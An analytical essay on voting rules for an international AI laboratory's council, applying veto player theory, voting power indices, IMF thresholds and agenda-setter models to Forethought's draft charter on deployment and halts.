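The proof works for any number of issues. Suppose all the existing players prefer some outcome to the status quo. Draw a line between that outcome and the status quo, then a second line that crosses it halfway at a right angle. All the existing players are on the outcome's side of the second line, and so is anyone who stands between them. (With more than two issues, the second line becomes a plane or its equivalent.)

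Extra voting requirements can be redundant in a similar way. Under the Treaty of Nice, decisions in an EU of 25 members needed a qualified majority of weighted votes, a majority of states, and states with 62% of the population. Tsebelis (2005), *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCS*, counts 1,204,448 possible coalitions that pass the weighted-vote test, and the other two tests exclude only 712 of them. Tsebelis concedes that such counts ignore what the governments want, so a type of coalition that is rare in the count may form often.

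### Hidden veto players

Actors without a vote under a charter may still be able to prevent a decision from taking effect. Tsebelis leaves courts and army officers out of the standard count because their power varies by country, but accepts that they can be veto players. During changes of government in France, parliamentary majorities copied the constitutional court's exact wording into their legislation so that the court would not strike down the laws.

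In a joint laboratory, the hidden veto players would include the government that hosts the data centres, the company that runs them, the suppliers of the chips, and whoever can physically switch the computers off. The next table adds actors like these to a council that needs seven votes to loosen a limit and three to tighten it. Their positions are illustrative.

| Hidden veto player | Position | What it can do | Stable limits |
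|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3 |
| Host government | 9 | Prevent tightening | 3 to 9 |
| Contracted company | 5 | Prevent tightening | 3 to 5 |
| Chip supplier | 1 | Prevent loosening | 1 to 3 |
| Host and supplier | 9 and 1 | Each as above | 1 to 9 |
| Holder of a switch | 2 | Tighten alone and prevent loosening | 2 |

If the host government can ignore a vote to halt, the low stop threshold has no effect. The council could vote to halt, but any limit from 3 to 9 would stay in force for as long as the host preferred it. With a reluctant chip supplier as well, the council would be as deadlocked as under unanimity.

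The absorption rule explains why unequal thresholds are especially vulnerable to this problem. If every change took seven votes, the core would run from 3 to 7, and a host at 6 with a veto over every change would make no difference. With thresholds of seven and three, the core is just the point 3, so the same host would widen it to the range from 3 to 6. A drafter who lowers the stop threshold should therefore put more effort into finding out whose cooperation a halt requires.

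The kill switches in Forethought's draft would weaken the host's hidden veto, but a switch can also transfer power, as the last row of the table shows. If its holder can stop a run alone and must agree before the run resumes, the holder decides instead of the third most cautious state, provided that the holder is more cautious than that state. A holder at 5 would therefore change nothing. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but would not be a founding member, so it could slow the laboratory's growth without having a seat on the council.

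Members can raise a threshold without amending the charter. Tsebelis notes that the US Senate formally passes laws by simple majority, but ending a filibuster (prolonged debate meant to block a bill) takes three fifths of the senators, so most important bills need 60 votes out of 100. Governments in France's Fourth Republic sometimes refused to count Communist votes in their favour, so they needed a larger majority among the other parties. If one of the nine states voted against every motion on principle, a rule of seven out of nine would in effect require seven of the other eight to agree.

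A drafter can find the hidden players by asking who must act for each decision to take effect. For a halt, that includes whoever cuts the power and whoever checks that the run has stopped. For a new run, it includes whoever delivers the chips, supplies the electricity and pays the bills.

### How well the theory predicts

Most tests of the theory use national governments, where parties in a coalition are the main veto players. In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999), Tsebelis studied labour laws in sixteen European countries and found that governments passed fewer significant laws when their veto players were further apart ideologically.

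Ganghof (2003) points out in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* that the most diverse governments passed only about one law fewer than single-party governments. The relationship between diversity and the number of laws passed is also not statistically significant without four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three of these lasted a very long time and so had longer to pass laws.

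A larger study, *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017), gives firmer support. It covers about 5,600 important reform measures in social, labour, economic and tax policy, from 13 countries between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s. Each party most clearly has a veto in coalitions that need every party for a majority. In those coalitions, Angelova and colleagues found that governments made significantly fewer reforms when their most extreme parties were further apart.

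Research on budgets supports a subtler prediction, that veto players preserve whatever policy is already in place. According to Tsebelis, Robert Franzese found that rich countries with many veto players kept their existing pattern of borrowing, whether high, as in Italy, or low, as in Switzerland.

Other cases fit less well. *No Irish Need Apply*, a 2010 test of the theory on significant laws passed in Ireland between 1949 and 2000, found that Irish parties and institutions conflict with some of its basic tenets. Mussel notes in *Consensus or Deadlock at the Last Gate* that some constitutions that look hard to amend change regularly, while others that look easy to amend seldom change. Mussel attributes this partly to the party system, which together with the voting rule determines the number of veto players. So the formal threshold alone is a poor guide to how often a body will act.

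Ganghof's main criticism is that researchers can almost always find a veto player explanation after the event. They have to decide who the veto players are and what each wants, and they often infer those preferences from the behaviour they are trying to explain. In one study, the British government made concessions on pension reform even though it seemed to face no other veto player. The researcher then kept the veto player explanation by counting the government as several players. Ganghof also doubts that Tsebelis's labour-law test could have refuted the theory. The test relied on experts' rough placement of parties from left to right, so researchers would probably have blamed a negative result on the placements rather than the theory.

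Preferences can also change. After the United States cut tax rates in 1986, other countries followed, including Australia and New Zealand, whose Labour governments did not generally favour tax cuts for the rich. Ganghof argues that finance ministers had changed their minds about the effects of high tax rates. An AI accident could similarly make all nine states more cautious at once, ending a deadlock that seemed permanent given their earlier positions.

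Members may also reject changes they slightly prefer. In Ganghof's example, an opposition party turns down a modest improvement because the government would get the credit. Suppose a state whose preferred limit is 3 will accept a new limit only if it is at most 60% as far from 3 as the current limit is. If the current limit is 8, the state will vote against 7 and hold out for 6 or lower. The core therefore shows only the minimum deadlock to expect.

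These criticisms matter less for a drafter, who can write down the players and their likely positions before any vote. It is best to try several plausible lists, because missing one hidden veto player can change the result more than misjudging a state's position.

Vetoes that block too much may not last. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) found that countries are more likely to weaken or abolish strong upper houses and other restrictive veto institutions, unless the institution's composition stays close to that of the body it checks. Denmark and Sweden abolished their upper houses, while Australia and Germany kept theirs.

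### Whether stable policy has to be rigid

Tsebelis treats commitment and adaptability as opposites. A government with many veto players can make credible promises because it can't easily break them, but for the same reason it responds slowly to new events. An AI council would want both, since its members need to trust its limits and to change them when models improve.

Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein (2010), in *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, dispute that policy stability and adaptability must conflict. They found no negative correlation between the two across countries, after allowing for income, region and legal tradition. Chile, for example, both keeps its policies more reliably than Argentina and adjusts them better after a shock. Countries with more veto players also did not adapt less. The comparison relies on broad indices and doesn't show what causes either quality, but it is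 evidence against a simple trade-off.

They also offer two models of how having more veto players could make policy more adaptable. In one, three players with different preferences make decisions in two periods, and those in power in the first can lock in their policy for the second. If only two hold power at a time, each has a one in three chance of losing power in the second period, so both may prefer a rigid policy to the risk that others will change it. If all three always hold power, none of them faces that risk, and they leave the policy open to adjustment.

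In the other model, the players meet repeatedly, and whoever writes the proposal can try to take most of the budget instead of sending it where it would do the most good. The other veto players have to agree to this, and they want a share. With more veto players, the proposer gains less by cheating, so cooperation is easier to sustain.

Tommasi and colleagues note that the argument about keeping a seat also applies to bodies that decide by majority. A council could therefore get this benefit without vetoes by giving all nine states permanent seats. If seven seats rotated among the nine instead, the states holding them would have a reason to limit what their successors could do, for instance by signing a ten-year contract with the company that trains the models.

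## Weighted votes: measuring power to start and power to block

So far each state on the council of nine has had one vote. Forethought's draft instead gives votes in proportion to investment, as the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank roughly do. Weighted votes make a threshold harder to judge, because a member's share of the votes can differ greatly from its share of the power.

Suppose three states hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51. The largest state needs one partner, and either of the others will do. Those two have only 50 votes between them, so they can't pass anything without the largest. The state with 49 votes therefore has no more power than the state with 1 vote.

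A member can have a vote but no power. *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund* (Leech, 2002) gives the example of Luxembourg, which had one vote in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community until 1973 but could never change a result. A motion needed 12 of the 17 votes, so Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other members cast exactly 11 votes in favor. That was impossible because the other five members each had two or four votes, which always added up to an even number.

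### Coleman's three measures

The sociologist James Coleman proposed a way to measure such differences. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, which became a book chapter in 1971, considers every possible pattern of yes and no votes and counts each pattern once. Three measures follow:

- The body's power to act is the share of all patterns that pass the motion.
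- A member's power to prevent action is the share of passing patterns that would fail if this member switched to no.
- A member's power to initiate action is the share of failing patterns that would pass if this member switched to yes.

Suppose *n* members vote, *ω* of the 2ⁿ possible patterns of yes and no votes pass, and *η* of those passing patterns would fail if a given member switched from yes to no. Reversing each switch turns a failing pattern into a passing one, so the member could also make *η* failing patterns pass. The group's power to act is then *ω*/2ⁿ, the member's power to block is *η*/*ω*, and the member's power to start is *η*/(2ⁿ − *ω*).

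With nine equal votes and a threshold of seven, 46 of the 512 possible voting patterns pass and 466 fail, so the power to act is 46/512, or 0.09. A member's vote decides the outcome when exactly six of the other eight vote yes, which can happen in 28 ways. The member's preventive power is therefore 28/46, or 0.61, and its initiating power is 28/466, or 0.06.

| Votes needed | Council's power to act | Each member's power to prevent | Each member's power to initiate |
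|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.002 |

The figures for individual members swap between thresholds of seven and three. A halt that needs three votes fails exactly when at least seven members oppose it, so the 466 voting patterns that fail at a threshold of seven correspond to the 466 that pass at a threshold of three. The same swap occurs with any two thresholds that add up to ten, so under such a pair a member has as much power to bring about a halt as to block a start.

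Leech applies the measures only to thresholds of at least one half, which prevent contradictory motions from both passing, but the arithmetic also works when three votes can halt an activity, provided that restarting it takes seven. To "initiate" here means to complete a majority for a motion that has already been proposed. The right to propose motions is a separate source of power.

Coleman found that a coalition inside a body can raise or lower that body's power to act, depending on how strict the coalition's own voting rule is. Suppose the Five Eyes states always cast their five council votes together and motions need seven. If they settle their position by simple majority, the council's power to act rises from 0.09 to 0.34, because three members in favor are enough to deliver all five votes. If they vote yes only when all five agree, it falls from 0.09 to 0.02.

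### How the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices differ

The two best-known measures of voting power also count how often a member is pivotal, meaning that its vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The absolute Banzhaf index is the chance that a member is pivotal if every other member votes by tossing a coin. It equals *η*/2ⁿ⁻¹, where *η* is the number of coalitions in which the member is pivotal and *n* is the number of members. The normalised version divides each member's count by the total for all members, so the shares add up to 100%. In the example with 50, 49 and 1 votes, the largest state is pivotal three times and each of the others once, so the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%.

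When members join a coalition one at a time, the pivotal member is the one whose votes bring it up to the threshold. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible joining orders in which it is pivotal. The largest of the three states is pivotal in four of the six orders and each of the others in one, so their shares are 67%, 17% and 17%.

The difference between the two is partly about what power means. Felsenthal and Machover (2005), in *Voting power measurement*, recount how researchers invented the measurement of voting power several times and came to confuse influence over a result with a share of a fixed prize. The Shapley–Shubik index comes from the theory of dividing such a prize. According to Leech, Coleman objected that a vote on a public good usually leads to an action with fixed consequences for everyone, leaving the winners nothing to divide. By that reasoning, Banzhaf's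 and Coleman's measures suit a vote on halting a run, while the Shapley–Shubik index might suit a vote on dividing the laboratory's revenue.

Coleman's measures are also more useful for choosing a threshold because they separate a member's preventive power from the body's power to act. The absolute Banzhaf index is twice the product of the two, so it can be the same for a rule that makes blocking easy and one that makes acting easy. With nine equal votes, for example, it is 0.11 at thresholds of both seven and three. The normalised index is even less useful here, since with equal votes it is one ninth for each state at every threshold.

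### The vote shares in Forethought's draft

Forethought divides the laboratory's equity into four parts. The United States gets 52%, the other eight founders share 15%, countries in good standing share 10%, and later buyers can acquire the remaining 23% in stages. Countries are in good standing if they keep to the limits on training and commit no aggression against members. Half of their 10% is split equally among them and half in proportion to population.

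With 52% of the votes, the United States alone can pass or defeat any motion that needs a simple majority. Its preventive and initiating powers are both 1, and those of all other members are zero. It could decide whether to halt a run even if every other member disagreed. Forethought intends the United States to control most decisions because that would make the project more acceptable to the United States and speed up decisions. But the other members most need an effective vote on decisions to halt.

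Major decisions need two thirds of the votes, but whether this constrains the United States depends on who holds the remaining 23% of the equity. Companies may buy equity but get no votes with it, so if they bought all of the 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes. The US share of the votes would then be 52/77, or 67.5%, enough to meet the two-thirds rule alone.

The same problem could arise on the first day, before anyone has bought any of the 23%. It is also unclear from the draft whether countries in good standing that have not joined may vote with their 10%, since it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership.

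| Equity that carries votes | US share of the votes | Does the US meet two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 52/67 = 77.6% | Yes |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 52/77 = 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders and later buyers, all of them countries | 52/90 = 57.8% | No |
| All of it | 52% | No |

In the second row, other countries would need to buy only slightly more than 1% of the equity to bring the United States below two thirds. This would change little, because the United States would then need just one small partner to get back to two thirds.

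Even if all the equity carried votes, some of those votes might have no power. Suppose each of the four groups voted as a bloc. The United States would have 67% with the other founders, just above two thirds, and 75% with the later buyers, but only 62% with the countries in good standing. It would therefore need either the founders or the buyers, and the votes of the countries in good standing would never matter. The founders' 15% would have as much power as the buyers' 23%, just as 1 vote had as much as 49 in the earlier example. Real countries would not vote in such neat blocs, but a drafter can use the calculation to find groups whose votes may never change the result.

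The draft gives seats on the board of governors only to countries with more than 1% of the investment. The eight other founders would each qualify if they split their 15% equally, since each would hold almost 1.9%. If they divided it in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand's share would fall well below 1% and it would not get a seat.

### What a second majority repairs

A double majority requires a motion to pass two counts, usually one by voting weight and one by number of members. Forethought's overview of international organisations includes several examples. Amendments at the International Development Association, the part of the World Bank that lends to the poorest countries, need the support of three fifths of the members, together holding four fifths of the votes. Ordinary decisions in the Council of the European Union need the support of at least 55% of the member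 states, representing 65% of the population.

The main text of Forethought's proposal requires six of the nine founders to agree to major decisions, so the United States needs five of the other eight, no matter how much equity is sold to companies. But the draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the votes. With 67.5% of the votes, the United States could then make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. This is probably an oversight, because the proposal says its rules for major decisions should constrain US power.

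The next table shows how much depends on the missing clause if companies buy the whole 23%. It also shows two rules for halting.

| Rule | Power to act | US power to prevent | US power to initiate | Each other founder's power to prevent | Each other founder's power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy: two thirds of the votes | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy: also six of nine founders | 0.18 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
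| Halt: simple majority of the votes | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Halt: over one third of the votes, or four founders | 0.82 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

The second majority gives the other founders power over deployment, but only until a model is deployed. Withdrawing it takes a simple majority of the votes, which the United States controls. If five other founders helped approve a model and all changed their minds after an accident, the United States could still outvote them and keep the model in use. Kill switches might help them stop it.

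Adding halts to the list of major decisions would make matters worse. The other founders would still need US consent to stop anything, and the United States would now need the consent of five of them to stop a model it considered dangerous.

A deployment must meet both tests, so it loses the support it needs as soon as holders of more than one third of the votes, or any four founders, oppose it. The matching stop rule should therefore join the two tests with "or" where the start rule uses "and", as in the last row of the table. The preventive and initiating powers then swap, as they did between thresholds of seven and three. The United States can still halt a deployment alone, as it can under the draft, but it can no longer block a halt that four other founders want.

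A drafter could also set the threshold at two thirds of all equity, including equity that carries no votes. The United States would then always need the support of other members holding nearly 15% of the equity. But if companies held 23%, other countries would hold only 25%, so a motion would need almost 87% of the votes that members could cast. Adding a headcount of members to the weighted vote is simpler, and it doesn't make deployment harder each time a company invests.

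### The IMF's 85% rule

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty, has used weighted votes since the 1940s. Each of its 191 members has a quota, which determines how much it pays in and most of its votes. According to the IMF, each member gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (a unit based on several major currencies) of its quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member. Basic votes make up 5.502% of the total. Most decisions of the IMF's board of governors need a simple majority of the votes cast, but some of the most important need 85% of all votes.

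The United States has 16.49% of the votes (Petróczy, 2025, *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*). The other 190 members together have 83.51%, so they cannot pass a decision that requires 85% without it. No other country can block such a decision alone, but small groups can. Japan, China and Germany, for example, together have 17.53%.

The American plan for the IMF required 80% of the votes for major decisions, when the United States was to have about a third of them. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation in the negotiations that created the IMF, warned in 1943 that such a rule would hinder the United States in making changes as much as it would help it block them. The negotiators adopted the rule, and in 1969 the members raised the threshold to 85% so that the United States could reduce its contribution and keep its veto.

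Leech put numbers on the warning, using the votes of 1999, when the United States had 17.55%.

| Share of votes needed | IMF's power to act | US power to prevent | US power to initiate | Japan's power to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| 85% | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.00001 | 1.00 |

With an 85% threshold at the IMF, only about one in 80,000 possible voting patterns passes a proposal. Compared with simple majority, this threshold raises the United States' power to block a little, from 0.76 to 1, but removes nearly all its power to start action. Leech concluded that the IMF should decide everything by simple majority, and that the United States should support this if it wanted more influence.

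The conclusion follows only if a member values the power to start activity as much as the power to block it. A state that cares mainly about preventing harmful decisions may reasonably accept the exchange, and a joint AI laboratory might have several members like that.

The normalised Banzhaf index would be misleading here because, as Leech notes, its shares of power cannot be compared between different thresholds. On current votes, Petróczy finds that the US share is 23.26% under simple majority but 2.91% under the 85% rule, the same as Japan, China and Germany. Yet the 85% rule gives the United States a veto that no other member has. These four countries have equal shares because coalitions large enough to reach 85% usually need every big member, so all of them are pivotal about equally often.

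The veto has delayed reform in practice. In 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to reforms that would give emerging economies more votes. Key parts needed acceptance by three fifths of the members, holding 85% of the votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014). The reforms reached that majority only when the US Congress approved them more than five years later, as Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform* reported. An AI laboratory with a similar rule would also depend on legislatures that have no seat on its council.

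Since then the members have avoided the issue. In December 2023 governors with nearly 93% of the votes approved a 50% increase in quotas, Shalal reported for Reuters. The increase is proportional for all members, so it would leave the US share and veto unchanged, as the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* points out. Members still had to consent to their own increases, and the executive board later moved the deadline for consent to 15 November 2026 (Yaregal 2026, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*).

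### Choosing weights and thresholds that give the intended power

If founders agree on how much power each member should have, they can choose a voting rule that produces that distribution. Petróczy keeps the IMF's weights fixed and varies the threshold, because weights usually reflect a bargain that is hard to reopen. Members' shares of power come closest to their shares of votes at a threshold of 58% or 60%, depending on the distance measure. At 58%, the United States would have 16.94% of the power, close to its 16.49% of the votes, and a proposal would pass under about 26% of all voting patterns.

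Leech keeps the threshold fixed and varies the weights. The method starts with a guess at the weights, calculates each member's power, adjusts the weights to partly close the gap between that power and its target, and repeats until the gap disappears. The United States would need about 14% of the votes to have 17.55% of the power on the board of governors under simple majority, but almost 70% under the 85% rule. Any agreement on weights is therefore incomplete until the members also agree on the threshold.

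Under a simple majority rule, a member with 52% of the votes has all the power, and neither method can fix this. The only remedies are to reduce that member's share, raise the threshold or add a second count.

Founders should also repeat the calculation whenever shares change. Petróczy cites a proof by Dietrich Fischer and Andrew Schotter that in any weighted system with at least seven voters, a member may gain power while losing votes. A later study by Jacob Dreyer and Schotter found 38 IMF countries whose power would rise under a proposed change that cut their share of the votes. Each stage of selling the 23% in Forethought's draft could have similar effects.

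### Whether it matters that the indices ignore preferences

All of these measures treat every voting pattern as equally likely, yet the quota vote of 2023 passed easily under a rule that about one pattern in 80,000 would satisfy. The nine-member council's power to act is 9%, but if each member favoured a motion with probability 0.8, the chance of reaching seven votes would be 74%.

Tsebelis, whose veto player theory starts from what each member wants, made this objection with Geoffrey Garrett. According to Leech, they argued that the indices explain nothing about decisions in the European Union because they leave out preferences. In the council of nine, with thresholds of seven and three, every index gives the states equal power. But if the states differ only in how cautious they are, the third most cautious one decides every time.

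Preferences may also matter most under the high thresholds that a drafter would consider for deployment. Petróczy describes work by Fuad Aleskerov and colleagues that accounted for which IMF members are likely to form coalitions. They found that the group of countries represented by the Netherlands had more power than the United States under the 85% rule, a result that does not appear in the classical indices.

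Leech replies that the indices are a tool for designing institutions and were never meant to model behaviour. Coleman had already written that the analysis could help predict what a body would do, but could not do so by itself. A charter may last for decades, while governments and their views of AI change every few years, so founders have a reason to ask how much power the rule gives each member regardless of who holds office. The two approaches can also be combined. Shapley (1977), in *A Comparison of Power Indices and a Nonsymmetric Generalization*, developed a version of the Shapley–Shubik index that allows for ideological differences. Felsenthal and Machover (2001), in *Myths and meanings of voting power*, called for studying formal and actual power together.

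The reply is convincing when a measure is exactly 0 or 1, because that result follows from the rule itself, whatever the members want. A state with 52% of the votes controls every simple majority, and a state with 16.49% can block a motion that needs 85%, even if neither ever uses that power. The reply is weaker for figures in between, such as 0.61 or 0.22, which depend on the coin tosses. These figures are useful for comparing two drafts, but they are not a reliable estimate of how often a state will get its way.

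Voting power can still matter where formal votes are rare, as on the IMF's executive board, which avoids them and looks for consensus. Leech argues that members seldom need to vote because they already know who would win, and bargain accordingly. In a laboratory where the United States would win any vote on a halt, the other founders would probably have to rely on persuasion, money or their kill switches.

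## Deciding who writes the proposal

Measures of voting power don't account for who writes the motion. In a joint laboratory, the contracted company or the technical staff would probably draft most deployment plans, because few of the nine governments could write one themselves. If members can only accept or reject a plan, its author becomes an agenda setter and can get much more of what it wants than the voting threshold seems to allow.

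### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Romer and Rosenthal modelled a public agency that wants to spend as much as possible and must put its budget to a vote. If the budget fails, spending falls back to a level fixed by law, such as zero or last year's amount. Voters can't choose the budget that most of them would like best, because nobody proposes it. They accept any budget that leaves them no worse off than the fallback, so the agency proposes the largest one that enough of them will accept.

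Suppose policy is a point on a line, the pivotal member's ideal point is *p*, and the reversion point is *r*, which is lower. If this member cares only about distance, it accepts a looser proposal *x* as long as *x* − *p* is no more than *p* − *r*. A permissive setter can therefore get up to

2*p* − *r*,

or its own ideal point if that is lower.

Suppose the nine states again have ideal points from 1 to 9, where 0 means no deployment and higher numbers mean wider release. If deployment takes seven votes, the pivotal state is at 3. A company that wants 9 writes the plan. If a failed vote means no deployment, the company can get 6, because the state at 3 finds 6 no worse than 0. If a failed vote leaves the model in limited internal use, at 2, the company can get only 4.

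| Votes needed to deploy | Pivotal state | Outcome if failure means 0 | Outcome if failure leaves 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 7 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 (no change) |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 2 (no change) |

A default that voters want to avoid therefore weakens the protection that a high threshold seems to give. Requiring seven votes with a fallback of 0 leads to the same outcome as requiring six votes with a fallback of 2.

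These figures assume that a limit that is too loose is no worse than one that is too strict by the same amount. If each step too loose is instead three times as bad as a step too strict, the state whose ideal point is 3 accepts nothing above 4 when a failed proposal leaves the limit at 0. The company can then get a limit only one step looser than that state's ideal point, instead of three.

Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that must demolish an old bridge to build a new one. The worse the old bridge, the more voters will agree to spend on its replacement. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a new one that every voter considers too expensive. A company could similarly use ministries' dependence on an ageing AI model to win approval for its replacement.

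Romer and Rosenthal also warned about a 1976 bill in the US Congress that would have required agencies to justify the budgets of federal programmes from zero every five years. They thought the threat of a zero budget might strengthen agencies whose programmes most legislators wanted to keep. An expiry clause in an AI charter might likewise strengthen whoever proposes the renewal, if members cannot accept letting the permission lapse.

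A setter can also decline to propose anything. If only the company can put motions to the council, a stop threshold of three has no effect, because a company that wants 9 will never propose a halt. A charter can leave deployment plans to the experts, but it should let any member propose a halt.

### What school budgets show

Oregon's school districts provided a good test of the model because state law based each district's fallback on its spending in 1916. In many districts this was too little to run the schools, and some schools closed for months after voters rejected a budget.

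Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted on budgets for 1971–72. They estimated that schools needed about $211 per student to stay open. Districts with a fallback budget just below this level proposed budgets 14.3% higher than those just above it. Voters also behaved as if they didn't know about state aid, and this raised proposed spending by roughly 30%, about twice the effect of the threat of closure.

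Officials also gained by resubmitting rejected budgets. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) had predicted that a setter allowed several attempts would start high and then reduce its request. But of the 42 districts that lost the first vote, 19 proposed the same budget again or a slightly larger one, and only ten cut it by more than 2%. All 111 districts eventually got a budget approved, four of them on the fourth attempt. Ladha and colleagues suggest that some voters changed their minds as closure approached, and that more supporters turned out. A charter could discourage this tactic by barring a company from resubmitting a rejected plan without new test results or a substantial change.

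A later change in Oregon's rules supports the model more directly. Between 1987 and 1990, a district whose budget was rejected still kept at least the previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation. *The twilight of the setter?* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2017) compared the results with those under the old rule and found that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to use the fallback as a threat.

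Proposers also respond to the threshold. In 2000, California cut the vote needed for school construction bonds from two thirds to 55%. Grosz and Milton (2022), in *Relaxing Electoral Constraints in Local Education Funding*, found that school and college districts became no more likely to propose a bond, but the proposed amounts rose by 59% and the approved amounts more than doubled. The reform also required regular election dates, a list of projects, annual audits and the support of two thirds of the district's board, so the lower threshold may not explain the whole increase. Still, a drafter who lowers a deployment threshold should expect more ambitious proposals as well as easier approval. In the council, lowering the threshold from seven votes to six raises the outcome from 6 to 8 when a failed vote means no deployment.

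Bolder proposals aren't always bad for voters. In *How Political Institutions Shape Education Spending*, Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer (2025) studied 7,511 bond votes in eight states and found that voters preferred extra classrooms while school districts preferred upgrades such as athletic facilities. But they estimated that student achievement in California would have grown 19% less if the state had kept its two-thirds rule. This is some evidence against setting a high threshold merely because the proposer's priorities differ from voters', though an unnecessary athletic facility does far less harm than an unsafe AI model.

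### Experiments with and without amendments

In *Bargaining in Legislatures*, Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer (2003) had groups of five students divide $25 by majority vote. Under a closed rule, the group voted immediately on a randomly chosen member's proposal. Under an open rule, another randomly chosen member could second the proposal or offer an amendment before the vote. The money shrank by a fifth with each further round.

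| | Closed rule | Open rule |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that agreed in the first round | 96.4% | 74.5% |
| Average amount the proposer kept | $8.30 | $6.21 |
| Late proposals that gave two members almost nothing | 65% | 4% |

Amendments made the division more equal, but delay cost the groups at least 5% of the money on average. Britz and Gersbach reanalysed the underlying theory in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* and found that open rules, which allow amendments, should lead to longer delays and less equal divisions than economists originally predicted.

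Even under the closed rule, proposers kept only about half of the $17 that theory predicted. In the first round, members rejected every offer below $4, and proposers seldom tested how little the others would accept. Experiments in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control* (Eavey and Miller, 1983) also found that a person with sole power to make proposals could bargain with the voters but not impose their favourite outcome. The 6 in the council example is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Rosenthal (2012) acknowledged in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process".

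Private talks can restore some of the proposer's advantage. The survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020) describes experiments by Agranov and Tergiman in which members could exchange messages before the proposal. Under majority rule, members competed for a place in the winning coalition by privately offering to accept less, so proposers kept more. Under unanimity, members talked mostly in public about fairness, and the results were more equal. A council that decides by seven votes could therefore require the company to discuss its plans with all nine states together.

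### When the proposer also chooses the tests

The company may know much more about the AI model than the states do, and it may decide which tests to run. Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023), in *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, added this power to the setter model. In their version, the voter doesn't know which policy would suit it best, and the proposer designs the test that informs it. They found that the proposer reveals only part of the truth when it expects the voter's interests to differ enough from its own.

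For example, suppose the council's pivotal state wants a limit of 6 if the model is safe and 0 if it is unsafe, and considers the two equally likely. The company wants 9 either way. Each side's loss rises with the square of the distance between the actual limit and the one it wants. If the proposal fails, the model stays in internal use at a limit of 2. Every safe model passes any test the company runs.

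| Test | Unsafe models that pass | Outcome | Company's average loss | Pivotal state's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Always 4 | 25 | 10 |
| Perfect | None | 9 if safe, 2 if unsafe | 24.5 | 6.5 |
| Lenient | Half | 6 after a pass, 2 after a fail | 19 | 10 |

The company does best with the lenient test. After a pass, the state puts the chance that the model is safe at two thirds, so its expected ideal point rises from 3 to 4 and it accepts 6. The state knows that half of unsafe models pass, but it would do no better by voting no. Publishing the test's error rate is therefore not enough to protect the state. The state needs a better test, which is a reason to let the council's own evaluators choose the tests and to give them access to the model before the company writes its plan.

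### Timing, repeated proposals and bundles

Whoever chooses the date of a vote may also control what happens if it fails. Suppose an older model's permission expires on 30 June. If the council votes on its replacement in April, rejection leaves the older model in use at 2, so the company can obtain 4. If the company waits until 30 June, rejection leaves the members with nothing, so it can obtain 6. The company could also delay an unfavourable test until after the vote, or submit a long plan just before a holiday.

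A setter who can make several proposals in a row may have even more power. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, give an example with four policies and three rounds of voting. Call the policies A, B, C and D. The setter likes A best and D least, and D is in force. Three voters rank them as follows:

- Voter 1: D, A, B, C
- Voter 2: B, C, D, A
- Voter 3: C, D, A, B.

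All three voters prefer D to A, yet they end up with A. The setter proposes C, then B, then A. Voters know that the last two rounds will lead to B if they reject C and to A if they accept it. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so they accept C. A majority then accepts B, and later A.

Ali and colleagues find that the setter usually can't get everything it wants when the disagreement is about a single quantity, such as how strict a limit should be. With three or more separate issues, it almost always can, given enough rounds. The same is true if proposals can include payments, under any voting rule that gives nobody a veto. In a council of nine, nine rounds would be enough, and the setter would not end up having to make the payments.

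### Remedies and their costs

**Amendments** let members offer the plan the company left out. Suppose the company proposes 6 to the council, and nothing is deployed if the proposal fails. If members can amend the plan by simple majority, they change it to 5, which gets the seven votes it needs. If tightening the plan takes three votes and loosening it takes seven, they change it to 3.

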